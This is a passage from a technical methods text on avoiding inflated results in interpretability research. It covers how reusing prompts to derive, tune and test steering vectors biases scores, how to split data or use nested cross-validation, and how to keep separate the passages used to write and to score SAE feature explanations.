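The problem persists with realistic numbers of prompts. Bringing the noise-only score below 0.55 takes about 63 pairs per effective dimension, or 6,300 pairs if D is 100. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares steering methods trained on 6 to 144 labelled examples per concept. Braun uses an unusually large set of 250 training samples, but noise alone would still put 74% of them on the correct side at D = 100.

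Choosing the layer with the best separation on the derivation prompts can also mislead. Noise scores Φ(√(D/n)) on those prompts, so a layer with a higher effective dimension looks better even if it contains no more information about politeness. In a model like Oskin's, with 50 pairs of pure noise and differences that vary as the activations do, the middle layers would score about 0.67 and the last layer about 0.88, so a researcher would choose the last layer even though the differences are all noise.

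### Steering is causal, but that does not help

This problem affects steering as well as reading a concept. In a steering experiment, the researcher adds the vector and changes nothing else, so any change in the replies can be attributed to the vector. But that conclusion only covers the prompts in the experiment. A researcher who publishes a politeness vector is claiming that it will make replies politer on prompts nobody has tried, and the derivation prompts are a biased sample for testing that claim.

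To see the bias, let fᵢ be the quantity measured on prompt i, such as the log-odds that the model gives the polite answer. Let gᵢ be its gradient, a list of how fast fᵢ changes with each number in the activation. Adding αv for a small strength α then changes fᵢ by approximately

α gᵢ·v = α gᵢ·dᵢ/n + (α/n)(the sum of gᵢ·dⱼ over the other pairs).

The first part is again a self-term. The product gᵢ·dᵢ is roughly the difference in output between the pair's two versions, and the researcher wrote the pair to make that difference positive. The self-term therefore helps even if the 50 pairs have nothing else in common.

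The inflation is easiest to see with a single pair, where v = d₁. Adding v at strength 1 to the activation of the blunt prompt gives exactly the activation of the polite prompt. In Braun's format, where the two versions of a question differ only in the answer letter, this amounts to inserting the prompt's own answer and then finding that the model gives it. The intervention is causal, but the result is not evidence about any other question. Single-pair vectors are fine if the test uses other prompts.

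The self-term shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but it can still matter. Suppose that, within each pair, switching from the blunt to the polite version raises the log-odds of a polite answer by 10, and that the pairs share no common direction. With 50 pairs and a strength of 5, the self-term adds 5 × 10/50 = 1 to the log-odds, enough to raise a prompt's chance of a polite answer from 50% to 73%. On new prompts, the vector would have no effect on average.

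These calculations treat the model as linear, which is reasonable for gentle steering. Sadeghi and Becker tested a related approximation, in which only the part of a steering vector that lies along the difference in means affects behaviour. Across 14 directions, its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00, depending on the model and concept. It predicted the sizes of the effects less well, and in Gemma, one of their three models, most predictions were too low. They kept the side effects of steering small, so the result does not extend to steering strong enough to distort the whole reply.

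For a difference in means, scoring on the derivation prompts inflates steering results less than reading results. The self-term in reading is a squared length, so it collects coincidences from all D directions, while the self-term in steering collects only those along gᵢ. If a pair's own difference moves its output twice as far as another pair's difference typically does, then with 50 unrelated pairs about 61% of the derivation prompts will shift the right way, compared with 92% for reading. The steering self-term is harder to detect, however, because shuffling the labels flips dᵢ at random but does not flip the politeness rating. The self-term therefore averages out in the shuffled runs but remains in the real one.

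### Vectors fitted by optimisation

Some researchers don't average activations. They search for a vector by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting it to increase the measured behaviour on a set of prompts. This removes the protection that steering had. Starting from zero, the first adjustment moves v in the direction of the average gradient, (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n. Its effect on prompt i is proportional to

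gᵢ·(g₁ + … + gₙ)/n = |gᵢ|²/n + (the sum of gᵢ·gⱼ over the other prompts)/n,

and the self-term is a squared length again, as in reading. It is positive whatever the prompts are about.

Later adjustments inflate the result further, because each one concentrates on the prompts whose replies have not yet changed as intended. To first order, asking for a particular change on each of 50 prompts gives 50 linear equations, and a vector in Llama 2-7B has 4,096 numbers that can be adjusted to solve them. As long as no prompt's gradient is a linear combination of the others, an exact solution exists, even if the researcher asks for politer replies on 25 prompts chosen by coin flips and blunter replies on the other 25. A difference in means cannot do this, because it cannot give extra weight to prompts whose replies are harder to change. Researchers limit this overfitting by capping the vector's length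 or stopping early, so an optimised vector may still be useful, but its success on the prompts used to optimise it is very weak evidence of that.

Correcting a direction for the spread within each class, as many probes do, has a similar effect. Sadeghi and Becker show this in a case with fewer examples than dimensions. As the correction approaches full strength, the direction approaches the part of the difference in means that is at right angles to every deviation within a class. All the polite training texts then get the same score, and all the blunt ones get another, so the direction separates them perfectly. The same would happen with random labels, so scores on the training texts could not have distinguished a good direction from a useless one near full correction. Sadeghi and Becker scored their directions on separate data, where the best ones, which used a more moderate correction,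 reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98.

### Picking the best setting

Now suppose the researcher derives the politeness vector from one set of prompts and tunes it on 50 others, trying 10 strengths at each of 32 layers. The vector does nothing, and the model replies politely half the time with or without it. At any one setting, the rate of polite replies has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7 percentage points. If the 320 settings were independent, the highest rate would on average be 2.9 standard errors above the true one. The researcher would therefore report about 70% polite replies, 20 percentage points above the true rate.

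The number of prompts affects the inflation more than the number of settings does. Ten settings would give an inflation of 0.11, and 3,200 would give about 0.25. Using 500 prompts with the original 320 settings would cut the inflation to about 0.065. A common approximation for K settings with standard error σ is σ√(2 ln K), which gives 0.24 in this example. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that this approximation is accurate only for large K. For K = 4, it gives 1.67 standard errors, but the correct value is 1.03.

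Searching over SAE features involves far more candidates. If a researcher compares 131,000 features on 50 pairs and none of them responds to politeness, the highest-scoring feature will still appear to differ between polite and blunt prompts by about 0.6 standard deviations. This estimate is only a rough guide because it assumes that the features are independent and roughly normal. Neither assumption is quite true, since most features are inactive on most texts.

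Real settings are not independent either, because all of them are tested on the same 50 prompts and neighbouring strengths at the same layer produce similar replies. If the sample contains easy prompts, every setting scores higher and the choice between them is unaffected. Selection inflates the winner's score only through luck that differs between settings. If the settings share half of their error variance, the inflation in the example falls from 0.2 to about 0.15, and if they share 90% it falls to about 0.065. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions and found that between 44% and 60% of the error variance was specific to the individual rewrite. Adjacent steering strengths probably share more of their error variance than the rewrites did, and distant layers perhaps less.

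### Measured selection effects

In Sadeghi and Becker's layer sweep, selection made almost no difference to the scores. They tried six directions at each of ten layers. When they chose the direction on one part of the held-out data and reported its score on the other, the layer they had fixed in advance came within 0.006 AUROC of the best layer for every model and concept. In the two cases they describe in detail, splitting the data this way changed scores by at most 0.003 compared with choosing and reporting on the same data, and the scores rose, whereas removing selection bias would lower them. The conditions were favourable for reusing data, because truthfulness had 2,938 held-out answers and sentiment had 1,000 reviews, there were only six directions to choose from at each layer, and the AUROC barely depended on the layer from three-eighths of the way through the model upward.

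Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found a small bias that still mattered. They audited their own AutoML system, a program that searches for the best model for a table of data. It had scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best score. From the shortcut formula, they expected this to inflate accuracy by at most 1.30 percentage points. To measure the inflation, they compared each reported score with the test score of the model the search would have chosen using separate validation data. The inflation averaged 0.27 points. It was zero on two-thirds of the data sets, because both methods chose the same model or an equally good one. On one data set it was 3.25 points.

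Part of the gap between 1.30 and 0.27 comes from candidates sharing test rows, as steering settings share prompts. Another part, as Zhang and Zhao note, arises because the formula compares the winner with an average candidate, whereas they compared it with one that validation had already picked as good. The formula's estimates therefore can't be discounted by a factor of five in general.

An average of 0.27 points is large relative to the system's median lead over its better rival, which was only 0.10 points. Changing only the selection rule lowered the share of data sets the system won from 37.5% to 32.7%. A larger fault in the original comparison was that the system had used more computing time than its rivals. With both faults corrected, its share of wins on the rerun data sets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its lead was no longer statistically significant.

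The median test set in that study had 6,000 rows, which gives a standard error of about half a percentage point. With 50 prompts, the standard error is 7 points, so the 0.27 would need to be scaled up in proportion for a test set that small.

Hu and Tang's experiments are closer in size to a typical steering study. Their systems proposed four new instructions at a time, scored them on a small set of questions, kept the best if it beat the current instruction, and repeated this with the same questions. With 16 questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a secondary analysis that subtracted any gap the starting instruction already had, inflation late in the runs averaged 7.2 points with 64 questions. This is probably the best available guide to inflation from tuning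 on 50 prompts, but it is rough. Each winner in their loops becomes the starting point for the next round, so the search adapts to the questions more than a search over a fixed grid of layers and strengths would.

### When reuse is nearly harmless and when it decides the result

Real concepts usually leave some trace in the activations, so the noise-only score is the worst case. If the pairs share a true average difference μ, the average score on the derivation pairs is

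|μ|² + tr S/n.

The self-term matters little when |μ|² is much larger than tr S/n. The table illustrates this for 50 pairs with noise spread evenly over 100 directions.

| Share of pairs that the ideal direction would get right | Measured on the 50 derivation pairs | Measured on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no effect) | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Almost 1 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |

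Scoring a vector on the pairs used to derive it raises the score for a strong concept by a few hundredths at most, for example from 0.96 to 0.99, but it can raise the score for a weak concept from 0.72 to 0.95, which hides the weakness. A high score on the derivation pairs is therefore compatible with every row of the table, including the first. The leave-one-out calculation distinguishes these cases without extra pairs, provided the existing pairs are independent.

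Selection follows a similar pattern. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) simulated experiments in which someone picks the best of several treatments and then estimates how good it is. When the treatments differed a lot, the uncorrected estimate worked best, because the same treatment won nearly every time and luck had little effect on the choice. When they were similar, the uncorrected estimate was too high, and cross-fitting, which chooses on one part of the data and measures on another, did better. They also found that the uncorrected ranking worked well for choosing a treatment. So a researcher who tunes on 50 prompts is probably right to keep the best setting, and needs new prompts only to measure how well it works.

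Comparisons between methods need more care than either table suggests, because one method's result may be inflated more than the other's. Suppose a researcher tries 320 settings of a new steering vector and 10 settings of an older one on the same 50 prompts, and neither vector has any effect. If the settings are independent, the new vector will appear to beat the older one by about 10 percentage points. Correlated settings would shrink this gap, but many published improvements are no larger than 10 points.

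How much reuse matters depends on the size of the claimed effect. Suppose a vector's setting is chosen from 320 options using 50 prompts, and the vector raises the rate of polite replies on those prompts from 50% to 95%. Selection alone cannot explain that increase, because luck would raise the rate to only about 70%. If the vector raises the rate to 65%, luck could explain the entire effect.

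## Splitting prompts to derive, tune and test a steering vector

A researcher can avoid inflating the result by giving each prompt only one job. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the claim and how to measure it.
2. Choose the unit to split by, which may be the pair, the question, the topic or the template.
3. Divide the units at random into derivation, tuning and test prompts.
4. Compute vectors from the derivation prompts and fix every setting on the tuning prompts.
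5. Run the test prompts once and report the result.

### The claim and the unit

A claim about the politeness vector might be that, at one fixed layer and strength, it raises the share of polite replies to requests on new topics, as rated by a particular model. Because the claim is about new topics, all prompts on a given topic must go on the same side of the split. If the claim were about new questions on familiar topics, the prompts could be split by question.

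A claim about a steering vector should name the measure used, because two reasonable measures can disagree. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model toward sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). They asked the steered model whether a transcript was sycophantic, and had a second model rate the steered model's own replies. With a difference-in-means vector at strength 1, the first measure moved away from sycophancy, while the second rose from about 1 to 9.71 out of 10. Anyone who chooses between these measures after seeing the test results is using the test prompts to select the measure.

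The right unit is the largest group of prompts that share accidents the claim doesn't cover. Suppose each topic has four pairs, and the activation differences of two pairs on the same topic have an average correlation of ρ. If a test pair has k siblings from its topic among n derivation pairs, the siblings add about

kρ tr S/n

to its reading score, even if politeness has no direction in common across topics. The self-term is tr S/n. With three siblings and a correlation of one third, the siblings therefore add as much as a full self-term, although the test pair itself played no part in the derivation.

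### Why a pair stays together

Shuffling the polite and blunt prompts individually can make a vector look worse in a reading test than it is, even though a difference in means doesn't require pairs. Suppose one prompt from each of 50 pairs is used to derive the vector and its twin to test it, with 25 polite and 25 blunt prompts in each set. If the polite prompt about a late parcel is in the derivation set, the vector points slightly toward late parcels. The blunt prompt about the same parcel then gets a high score, as if it were polite.

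The same pull toward the wrong label affects every twin. If the activations don't encode politeness, twins share exactly the same topic, and topics vary evenly over 100 directions, the AUROC is about 0.02 instead of the 0.5 expected by chance. The pull could easily hide a real but weak effect.

In a steering test, the bias usually goes the other way. In Braun's format, the two halves of a pair are the same question with different answers. Splitting a pair between the derivation and test data puts a test question and one of its answers into the derivation data, so the vector contains a small push toward the desired answer to that question.

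The same rule applies to reordered questions. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tests sycophancy with questions whose answer options appear in two orders. It splits the questions evenly between tuning and testing, and keeps both orders of each question in the same half. It then repeats the tuning and testing with several random seeds, so 12% to 15% of its test questions were also used for tuning. Roughly the same share of any selection bias would remain in the reported scores. A researcher can avoid this overlap by drawing the split once and saving the list.

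### Tuning without touching the test prompts

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced the method that Braun uses. They derived vectors for seven behaviours from 290 to 1,000 question pairs each and held out 50 questions per behaviour. To find the best layer, they tried every layer at strengths of −1 and 1 and measured the effect on the held-out questions. They then reported the effect at the chosen layer on the same 50 questions, so their test was independent of the derivation but not of the choice of layer.

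This probably made little difference to their main results. The best layers were close together for all seven behaviours, so the choice did not depend much on a chance result for any one of them. Some effects were also very large. In the 13-billion-parameter model, steering raised the average probability of the corrigible answer, the one accepting human correction, from 0.57 to 0.83. The layer search is a bigger concern for small effects. Most of the open-ended tests were not independent of it either, because Panickssery and colleagues made those prompts by removing the answer options from held-out questions. For sycophancy, they wrote new prompts.

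Braun avoids the problem by not tuning. Each of the 36 behaviours has 1,000 questions, of which 250 are used to derive the vector and 500 to test it. Layer 13 comes from earlier work, and the default strength is 1. Braun also ranks behaviours by the slope of the effect across seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, so there is no need to pick a best strength. The choice of layer is not entirely independent of the data, since Panickssery and colleagues had found layer 13 best for the same model using some questions from the same public collection. But because all 36 behaviours share one layer, a lucky choice can have little effect on the results. With 500 test questions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 7 points for 50 questions.

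A simple rule can also replace the layer search. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the layer just past the middle of every model. It chooses the steering strength once, on a development set with one small model, and reuses that strength everywhere. A rule like this may lower the result by picking a mediocre layer, but it can't inflate the result.

Researchers who need to tune can do so with very few prompts per concept if they test many concepts. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared steering methods on 500 concepts, using 144 examples per concept for derivation. To test steering, they generated replies to 10 instructions per concept at 14 strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to calculate the reported score, which combines ratings for the concept and for the reply's relevance and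 fluency.

Five instructions are too few to judge a vector for any single concept, and a strength chosen on them will often be wrong. But averaging the scores over 500 concepts gives a fair and reasonably precise comparison of methods. The split matters because Wu and colleagues also tested ordinary prompting, which has no strength to tune. If they had reported scores for the best of 14 strengths on the same instructions used to choose it, every steering method would have had an unfair advantage over prompting. Prompting scored highest, with an average of 0.894 out of 2, against 0.239 for the difference in means.

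Wu and colleagues did reuse one quantity across data sets, scaling each steering strength by the largest activation in the examples reserved for testing concept detection. This is harmless for the steering scores, which come from different prompts, because the scaling doesn't depend on how well any steered reply turned out.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, followed the full three-way procedure for seven behaviours in four models. Sycophancy had 900 pairs for derivation, 300 for tuning and 300 for testing, while corrigibility had 204, 68 and 68. Raj used the tuning questions to choose a layer, then picked the strength at that layer with the largest effect among those that kept losses on three general-ability benchmarks within a limit. The benchmarks had separate tuning and test questions. Raj changed nothing after that, even when a test failed.

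The effects on tuning and test questions had a rank correlation of 0.945. This is good evidence that tuning found settings that worked, but the rank correlation would be just as high if every effect had shrunk by a third. The chosen settings met the limits on ability loss less reliably. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of them passed both the behaviour and ability tests on new questions, compared with 72.7% with a limit of three points. Some settings had probably met the stricter limit on the tuning questions by luck. The ability test also required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit, so with 1,500 questions or fewer per benchmark, even a harmless setting could fail.

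Tuning can safely use a circular measure if the final test is independent. *Sweep Less, Steer More* ranks layers by how well the derivation activations separate along the vector, a measure that contains self-terms. It then picks the strength on 50 validation questions and reports accuracy on 50 test questions, where a layer that ranks highly only because of its self-terms will score low. Trying only the three top-ranked layers recovered a median of 97% of the improvement found by searching 22 layers.

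It also helps to decide in advance how to break ties. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) chooses the steering layer on validation data at provisional strengths, then tunes the strengths at that layer. It breaks ties in favor of the lower layer and the smaller total strength, and fixes the configuration before testing.

If a test fails, the researcher should report the failure. Changing the layer and rerunning the same prompts would turn them into tuning prompts, even if the change was well justified, so the researcher should test the revised vector on new prompts.

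### When an experiment makes several choices

Some experiments derive more than one thing from data, and each derivation needs its own prompts. Dahiya and Blondin (*Copying Before Suppression*, 2026) studied sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone whose name the model must predict. The name should be "Mary", but early in training, models from the Pythia family tend to give a higher probability to "John", the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin wanted to know which attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another, cause this mistake.

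They used four sets of prompts. They replaced each head's output in turn on the first set and kept the heads whose replacement helped the correct name by two measures, which left 21 of 144 heads in one model. They ranked these heads on a second set and then fixed the list. Next, they averaged each head's output over a third set of 64 items, in which no name repeats. They then replaced the heads' normal outputs with these averages on a fourth set of 192 items and measured the change.

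The averages resemble a steering vector because they are activations computed from one set of prompts and inserted into another. Dahiya and Blondin therefore made sure the third and fourth sets shared no names or sentence templates. Each item contained a pair of names in both orders, so both orders stayed in the same set. The ranking step turned out to be unnecessary because all 21 heads remained on the final list.

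In that model, the replacement raised the correct name's log-odds against the repeated name by 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 1.13. The interval comes from resampling templates first and then items within each template. Resampling items alone generally gave narrower intervals, because it ignored the similarity between items that share a template. If prompts are split by template, the error bar should also be calculated by resampling templates.

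A researcher can also use cross-validation to tune a reading direction without a separate tuning set. Bajwa and Poesio put 80% of their data into training and chose the layer by five-fold cross-validation within that 80%. They divided the training pairs into five parts, or folds, keeping both halves of each pair in the same fold. At each of 32 layers, they derived a direction from four folds and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until they had used every fold for scoring. They chose layer 12 for deception, 20 for high-stakes situations and 19 for sycophancy. They then derived the final directions from all the training data and tested them on the remaining 20% and on different data sets.

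Bajwa and Poesio also chose the layers for steering on training transcripts, using the measured effect of difference-in-means vectors. Self-terms may have influenced which layers were chosen, but they couldn't inflate the score on other transcripts. Another bias remains, which Bajwa and Poesio disclose. They picked all the layers using the difference in means, then compared it at those layers with logistic regression, another way to find a direction. This gives the difference in means a small advantage, which can be removed by tuning each method separately, as Wu and colleagues did.

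### What to do with few prompts

Suppose a behaviour is rare and the researcher has only 40 pairs, spread over 10 topics. A three-way split might leave 12 prompts for the test, which gives a standard error of at least 14 percentage points. Cross-validation makes better use of the data because each pair is held out for testing once.

If the layer and strength are already fixed, ordinary cross-validation is enough. The researcher divides the topics into five folds and uses each fold once to test a vector derived from the other four. Leaving out one topic at a time is the same method with ten folds, one per topic. It gives each vector slightly more data and directly tests whether the vector works on a new topic. Leaving out one pair at a time would not test this, because other pairs on the same topic would stay in the derivation data.

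If the researcher also has to choose settings, the cross-validation needs a second layer inside the first. This is nested cross-validation:

1. Set aside one fold, which is two topics and eight pairs, as the outer test fold.
2. Run a separate cross-validation on the other 32 pairs to choose the layer and strength.
3. Derive a new vector from all 32 pairs with those settings.
4. Test it on the eight pairs set aside in the first step.
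5. Repeat with each of the other four folds.

Running ordinary cross-validation for every setting and reporting the best score is a common shortcut, but it brings back the selection bias.

The nested version takes more computing time. With 12 settings, each outer fold needs 32 × 12 = 384 steered replies for tuning, or 1,920 over the five folds. The 40 steered test replies and 40 unsteered ones for comparison bring the total to 2,000. This is manageable for short replies and an automatic rater.

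Nested cross-validation evaluates the procedure for deriving a vector, not any single vector. It produces five vectors, perhaps at five different layers, and averages their scores. For actual use, the researcher would normally run the procedure again on all 40 pairs and get a sixth, untested vector. The average is a reasonable and usually slightly pessimistic estimate of how well this vector will work, since the five tested vectors each used only 32 pairs. The average is less informative if the results differ across folds. If the procedure selected layer 12 in three folds and layer 25 in two, the researcher should report that along with the average.

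Error bars are also harder to calculate. Any two of the five derivation sets share three quarters of their pairs, and every pair tested in one fold helps derive the vectors for the other four. The usual formula therefore tends to give an error bar that is too small, as it does for leave-one-out scores.

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, dealt with a similar problem using 100 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on 25 topics. They wanted to know whether two samples of topics would give the same sentiment direction. They used 10 topics to choose a layer and the other 15 to measure agreement between directions derived from separate halves. For the error bars they used a jackknife, which recalculates the result with each topic left out in turn. If T₋ⱼ is the result without topic j, T̄ is the average of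 these results, and there are m topics, the standard error is

√[((m − 1)/m) × the sum of (T₋ⱼ − T̄)² over all topics].

Said and colleagues kept the chosen layer fixed while they did this, so the intervals don't include uncertainty about the choice of layer. They also repeated the selection and evaluation with 20 different divisions of the same topics to see how much the division mattered. For English text in one model, the main division gave an agreement (cosine similarity, where 1 means identical directions) of 0.473, the lowest of the 20. The median was 0.717. If they had used only one division, they could have badly underestimated how reproducible this direction is.

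Repeating the division is a good way to find such accidents, provided the researcher chooses the main division before seeing any results. The spread of results is not a confidence interval, because all 20 divisions use the same 100 pairs. When a precise error bar is needed, writing 50 new test prompts is often simpler than working out how the folds depend on each other.

### Vectors optimised on one example

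A researcher can also optimise a vector on a single example, for instance by raising the probability of a chosen reply to one prompt. Some of these vectors change behaviour on many other prompts, although results vary greatly with the training example. The method is useful when there are too few examples of a behaviour to compute a difference in means.

All the evidence that a vector optimised on a single example generalises has to come from other prompts, which should be on other topics. The choice of training example is also a setting to tune. If someone optimises 20 vectors on 20 different examples, tries them all on the test prompts and reports the best one, the score is inflated even though no vector was optimised on a test prompt. The researcher should pick the best vector on tuning prompts and test only that one.

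To support a claim about the method, such as that single-example optimisation usually works, the researcher should run all 20 vectors on the test prompts and report the median and range. Testing one vector on a thousand prompts can measure its effect precisely, but not how much the effect would change with another training example.

### Choosing SAE features for steering

Instead of deriving a vector, a researcher may look for an SAE feature that is more active on polite prompts than on blunt ones and steer with that feature's direction. The autoencoder learned the direction from other text, so the direction has no self-term. The choice of feature still depends on the contrast prompts, so they count as derivation prompts. A researcher who adds several features together, weighting each by how strongly it responds to the prompts, is again fitting a direction to those prompts.

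A feature's response to a concept is also a poor guide to how well it steers. Wu and colleagues compared choosing a feature by its existing label with choosing the feature that best separated the training examples. The second method was much better at detecting concepts in new text (average AUROC of 0.917 against 0.695) but slightly worse at steering (0.157 against 0.165).

A researcher should therefore use the derivation prompts only to make a shortlist of perhaps 10 features. The researcher then steers with each feature at a few strengths on the tuning prompts to find which one changes the replies, and measures that feature's effect on the test prompts. The researcher has to split the prompts before making the shortlist.

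### A plan for 200 pairs

Suppose the researcher has 200 pairs, four on each of 50 topics. Pairs on the same topic are somewhat alike, so assume a correlation of 0.2 within topics for both activation differences and replies. This increases the standard error of a test by a factor of √(1 + 3 × 0.2), or about 1.26. The table gives the error for a rate of polite replies near 50%, where it is largest. It also shows how accurately the vector would detect politeness in new pairs if the concept is weak, with noise spread over 100 directions and an ideal direction that classifies 84% of pairs correctly.

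| Pairs to derive / tune / test | New pairs the vector reads correctly | Standard error of the test | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 40 / 60 | 73% | 8.2 points | ±16 points |
| 80 / 40 / 80 | 72% | 7.1 points | ±14 points |
| 60 / 40 / 100 | 70% | 6.3 points | ±12 points |
| 80 / 0 / 120, settings fixed in advance | 72% | 5.8 points | ±11 points |
| Nested cross-validation, five folds | 76% | At least 4.5 points | At least ±9 points |

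Moving 40 pairs from derivation to testing lowers reading accuracy by only three percentage points, even for this weak concept, and noticeably narrows the interval. The second row is a sensible default. If an earlier study or a simple rule can supply the layer and strength, the fourth row is better. Nested cross-validation gives the smallest calculated error, but dependence between the folds will make the actual error larger, and the result describes the procedure rather than any single vector.

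With the default plan, the researcher draws 20 topics for derivation, 10 for tuning and 20 for testing, and saves the list. A score on the 40 tuning prompts has a standard error of about 10 points, which is too large to distinguish between 320 settings. Testing three layers and four strengths is enough. If two settings score within a few points of each other, the researcher should choose the weaker one, which is less likely to damage the replies. Once the settings are fixed, the researcher can recompute the vector from all 120 derivation and tuning pairs and rescale it to its original length, so that the chosen strength still produces a change of the same size. This would raise the reading accuracy from 72% to about 74%.

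The test then compares steered and unsteered replies to the same 80 prompts. Suppose steering turns 24 blunt replies polite and 4 polite replies blunt. The rate of polite replies rises by 20/80, or 25 percentage points. The standard error of this change is 6.0 points if the prompts are independent and about 7.6 after allowing for shared topics. The larger error gives a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 40 points, so the vector very probably works, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

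More test prompts would narrow the interval, and they take less work to write than derivation prompts because a steering test doesn't need a polite version of each one. Adding 240 single prompts on 60 new topics would cut the standard error to about 3.8 points.

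## Keeping separate examples for writing and scoring a feature explanation

Feature explanations need the same division of data as steering vectors, but the data are text passages instead of prompts. *DECODE* (2026) notes that explainers tend to write explanations that don't match the feature. Researchers therefore score each explanation on passages they withheld from the explainer.

### From recorded activations to a score

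Paulo and colleagues released delphi, an open-source program that runs the whole procedure. They first ran 10 million tokens of text through the model and recorded where each feature was active. This can be the same text that the SAE was trained on, because the score only measures how well an explanation describes a finished feature. Their scores changed little when they used a different data set.

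A feature that rarely activates may not supply enough examples for both the explainer and the scorer. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of the features in each layer were active at most 200 times in those 10 million tokens, and 15% were never active. A researcher can run more text through the model, or leave out the rare features and report how many there were. Adding passages the explainer has already seen to the scorer's set would make the test circular again.

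The next step is to divide the activating passages between the explainer and the scorer, and mix the scorer's share with passages where the feature is inactive.

The inactive passages show when an explanation is too broad. If the explanation of the regret feature were "people talking about the past", the scorer would accept almost every expression of regret. Only its mistakes on inactive passages would lower the score.

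Random inactive passages make this test easy, because few of them are close to the feature's subject. Near misses, such as a company's letter thanking a customer for waiting, are harder. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses both random passages and near misses, which it defines as inactive passages on which a feature with a similar direction is active. Near misses defined this way can include cases of feature absorption, a known fault of SAEs. In feature absorption, as *DECODE* describes it, a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, on which another feature is active instead. For randomly chosen features in eight models, near misses lowered the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.16 compared with random passages, when Qwen2.5-32B wrote the explanations and Mistral Small scored them. Any comparison of scores therefore has to use inactive passages chosen in the same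 way.

The last step is to compute the score. In simulation, the scorer predicts an activation sₜ for every token t, and the researcher compares it with the true activation aₜ. With ā and s̄ for the averages over all tokens in all the scored passages, the score is the Pearson correlation

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(sₜ − s̄)²].

If four tokens have activations 0, 0, 8 and 0 and the scorer predicts 0, 2, 6 and 0, the correlation is 0.94. Doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged, because it measures how well the predictions match the pattern of activations, not their scale.

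In detection and fuzzing, the scorer answers yes or no for each passage. The usual summary is balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ × (share of activating passages accepted + share of non-activating passages rejected).

The share of activating passages that a scorer accepts is also called recall. A scorer that accepts 75 of 100 activating passages and rejects 90 of 100 non-activating ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.825. A scorer that accepts everything, or rejects everything, gets 0.5 regardless of how many passages of each kind there are.

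Passages that the explainer has already seen inflate only the recall half of balanced accuracy. A simulation score combines activating and non-activating passages in one correlation, so the effect is harder to work out.

### How existing pipelines divide the examples

According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, OpenAI ran 50,000 texts through the model in 2023 and used the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly to write its explanation. Neurons are rarely active, so the researchers would have learned little from scoring on random texts alone. According to *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, each neuron's scoring set contains ten sequences: the five that activate it most strongly and five random ones.

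If a program takes the texts for writing an explanation and the texts for scoring it from the top of the same ranking, the two sets can overlap. For example, if it used texts 1 to 20 for the explanation and texts 1 to 5 for the score, the explainer would have seen every activating text in the test. Assigning the ranked texts alternately to two sets, before using either, avoids this. The counts alone don't show whether OpenAI did so.

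Later test sets were larger. Paulo and colleagues show the explainer 40 passages, then score each explanation on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages, which they describe as different contexts from those shown to the explainer. The activating passages include ten from each tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. Detection and fuzzing make tests of this size affordable. Paulo and colleagues estimate that, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as scorer and 100 passages per feature, detection costs $588 per 100,000 features, compared with about $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

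*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares whole SAEs, so it needs an accurate average over many features more than an accurate score for any one of them. For each of 1,000 features, GPT-4o mini writes an explanation from the most strongly activating sequences and others sampled in proportion to their activation. It then judges 14 test sequences: the top two, two sampled in proportion to activation, and ten random ones. With only four activating sequences, a single feature's score is very noisy, but the average over all the features can still be precise.

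SAEBench also reports plain accuracy. If none of the ten random sequences activates the feature, a scorer that marks every sequence as non-activating is right on 10 of 14, or 71%, so a score in the seventies is weaker evidence for an explanation than it may seem. Karvonen and colleagues explain how they choose the sequences for each set but don't explicitly say that the two sets are disjoint. Anyone who relies on the benchmark can check the code to confirm that they are.

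*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* has the strictest separation, taking the examples for writing and scoring from different articles. The explainer gets up to 30 passages, including the ten with the strongest activations and five from each quarter of the activation range. The boundaries between the quarters also come from the explainer's articles, so the scorer's articles don't affect which passages the explainer gets.

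| Pipeline | Passages for the explainer | Activating passages for the scorer | Other passages for the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Top 20 | 5 | 5 random |
| Paulo and colleagues | 40 | 100 | 100 non-activating |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Strongest, plus a weighted sample | 4 | 10 random |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Up to 30 | Up to 50 | Up to 50 random and 50 near misses |

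Using separate examples to write and score explanations doesn't make scores from different pipelines comparable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* swapped the explainer and scorer roles between two language models, keeping the articles and features the same. For the 100 most important features of its standard GPT-2 SAE, the AUROC was 0.47 when Qwen explained and Mistral scored, and 0.67 when Mistral explained and Qwen scored.

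### The overlap in delphi

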